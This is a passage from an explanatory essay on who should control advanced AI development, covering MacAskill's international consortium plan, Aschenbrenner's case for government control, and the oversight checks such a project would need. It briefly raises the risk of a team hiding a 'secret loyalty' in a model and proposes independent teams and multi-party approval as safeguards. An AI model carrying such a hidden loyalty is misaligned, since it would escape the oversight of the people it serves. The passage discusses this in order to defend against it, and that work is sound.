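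Countries in good standing would divide 10 percent of the shares, half equally and half by population, which would give India a little under 1 percent. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent evenly, New Zealand would have about twice as much as India. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, would not be a founder, though it could buy shares. MacAskill accepts that his plan underrepresents most of humanity, but defends it as perhaps the best that the United States would agree to.

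Friendly countries could also turn to other suppliers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report warns that threats to cut off foreign access could drive Europeans to Chinese models. A consortium that promised reliable access would reduce that risk but give up some exclusive control.

MacAskill has grown more doubtful about an international project since he first drafted the plan. He worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He also now thinks it more likely that AI progress will be less explosive and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. Both changes strengthen the case for regulated private companies.

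### When would state control be safer?

Aschenbrenner is right that elections and courts give a democratic government checks that a company lacks. A company's own checks can be weak. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days. If one organisation is going to control a machine that could defeat an army, an elected government is a better candidate than a company.

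But the government's checks work only if the people responsible for them know what the project is doing. Most members of Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project, so a new one would need a committee with its own technical staff and enough access to examine the models. Those inspectors would also need protection from the president. In January 2025, for example, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies.

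A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes gives little protection against surveillance because, as Amodei points out, the law has not caught up with it. Congress would also need to restrict domestic uses before the systems were ready, and to require that several people from different institutions approve any change to whom a model obeys. At least two independent teams should build and test the models, because a single team could more easily hide a secret loyalty in them.

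Courts could enforce such rules, but they may be slow or divided, as they were in the Anthropic case. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures within a month, but her final ruling took six months, and another court then upheld part of what the Pentagon had done. A six-month delay is tolerable in a contract dispute but would be far too long if officials were using the project's AI to stay in power.
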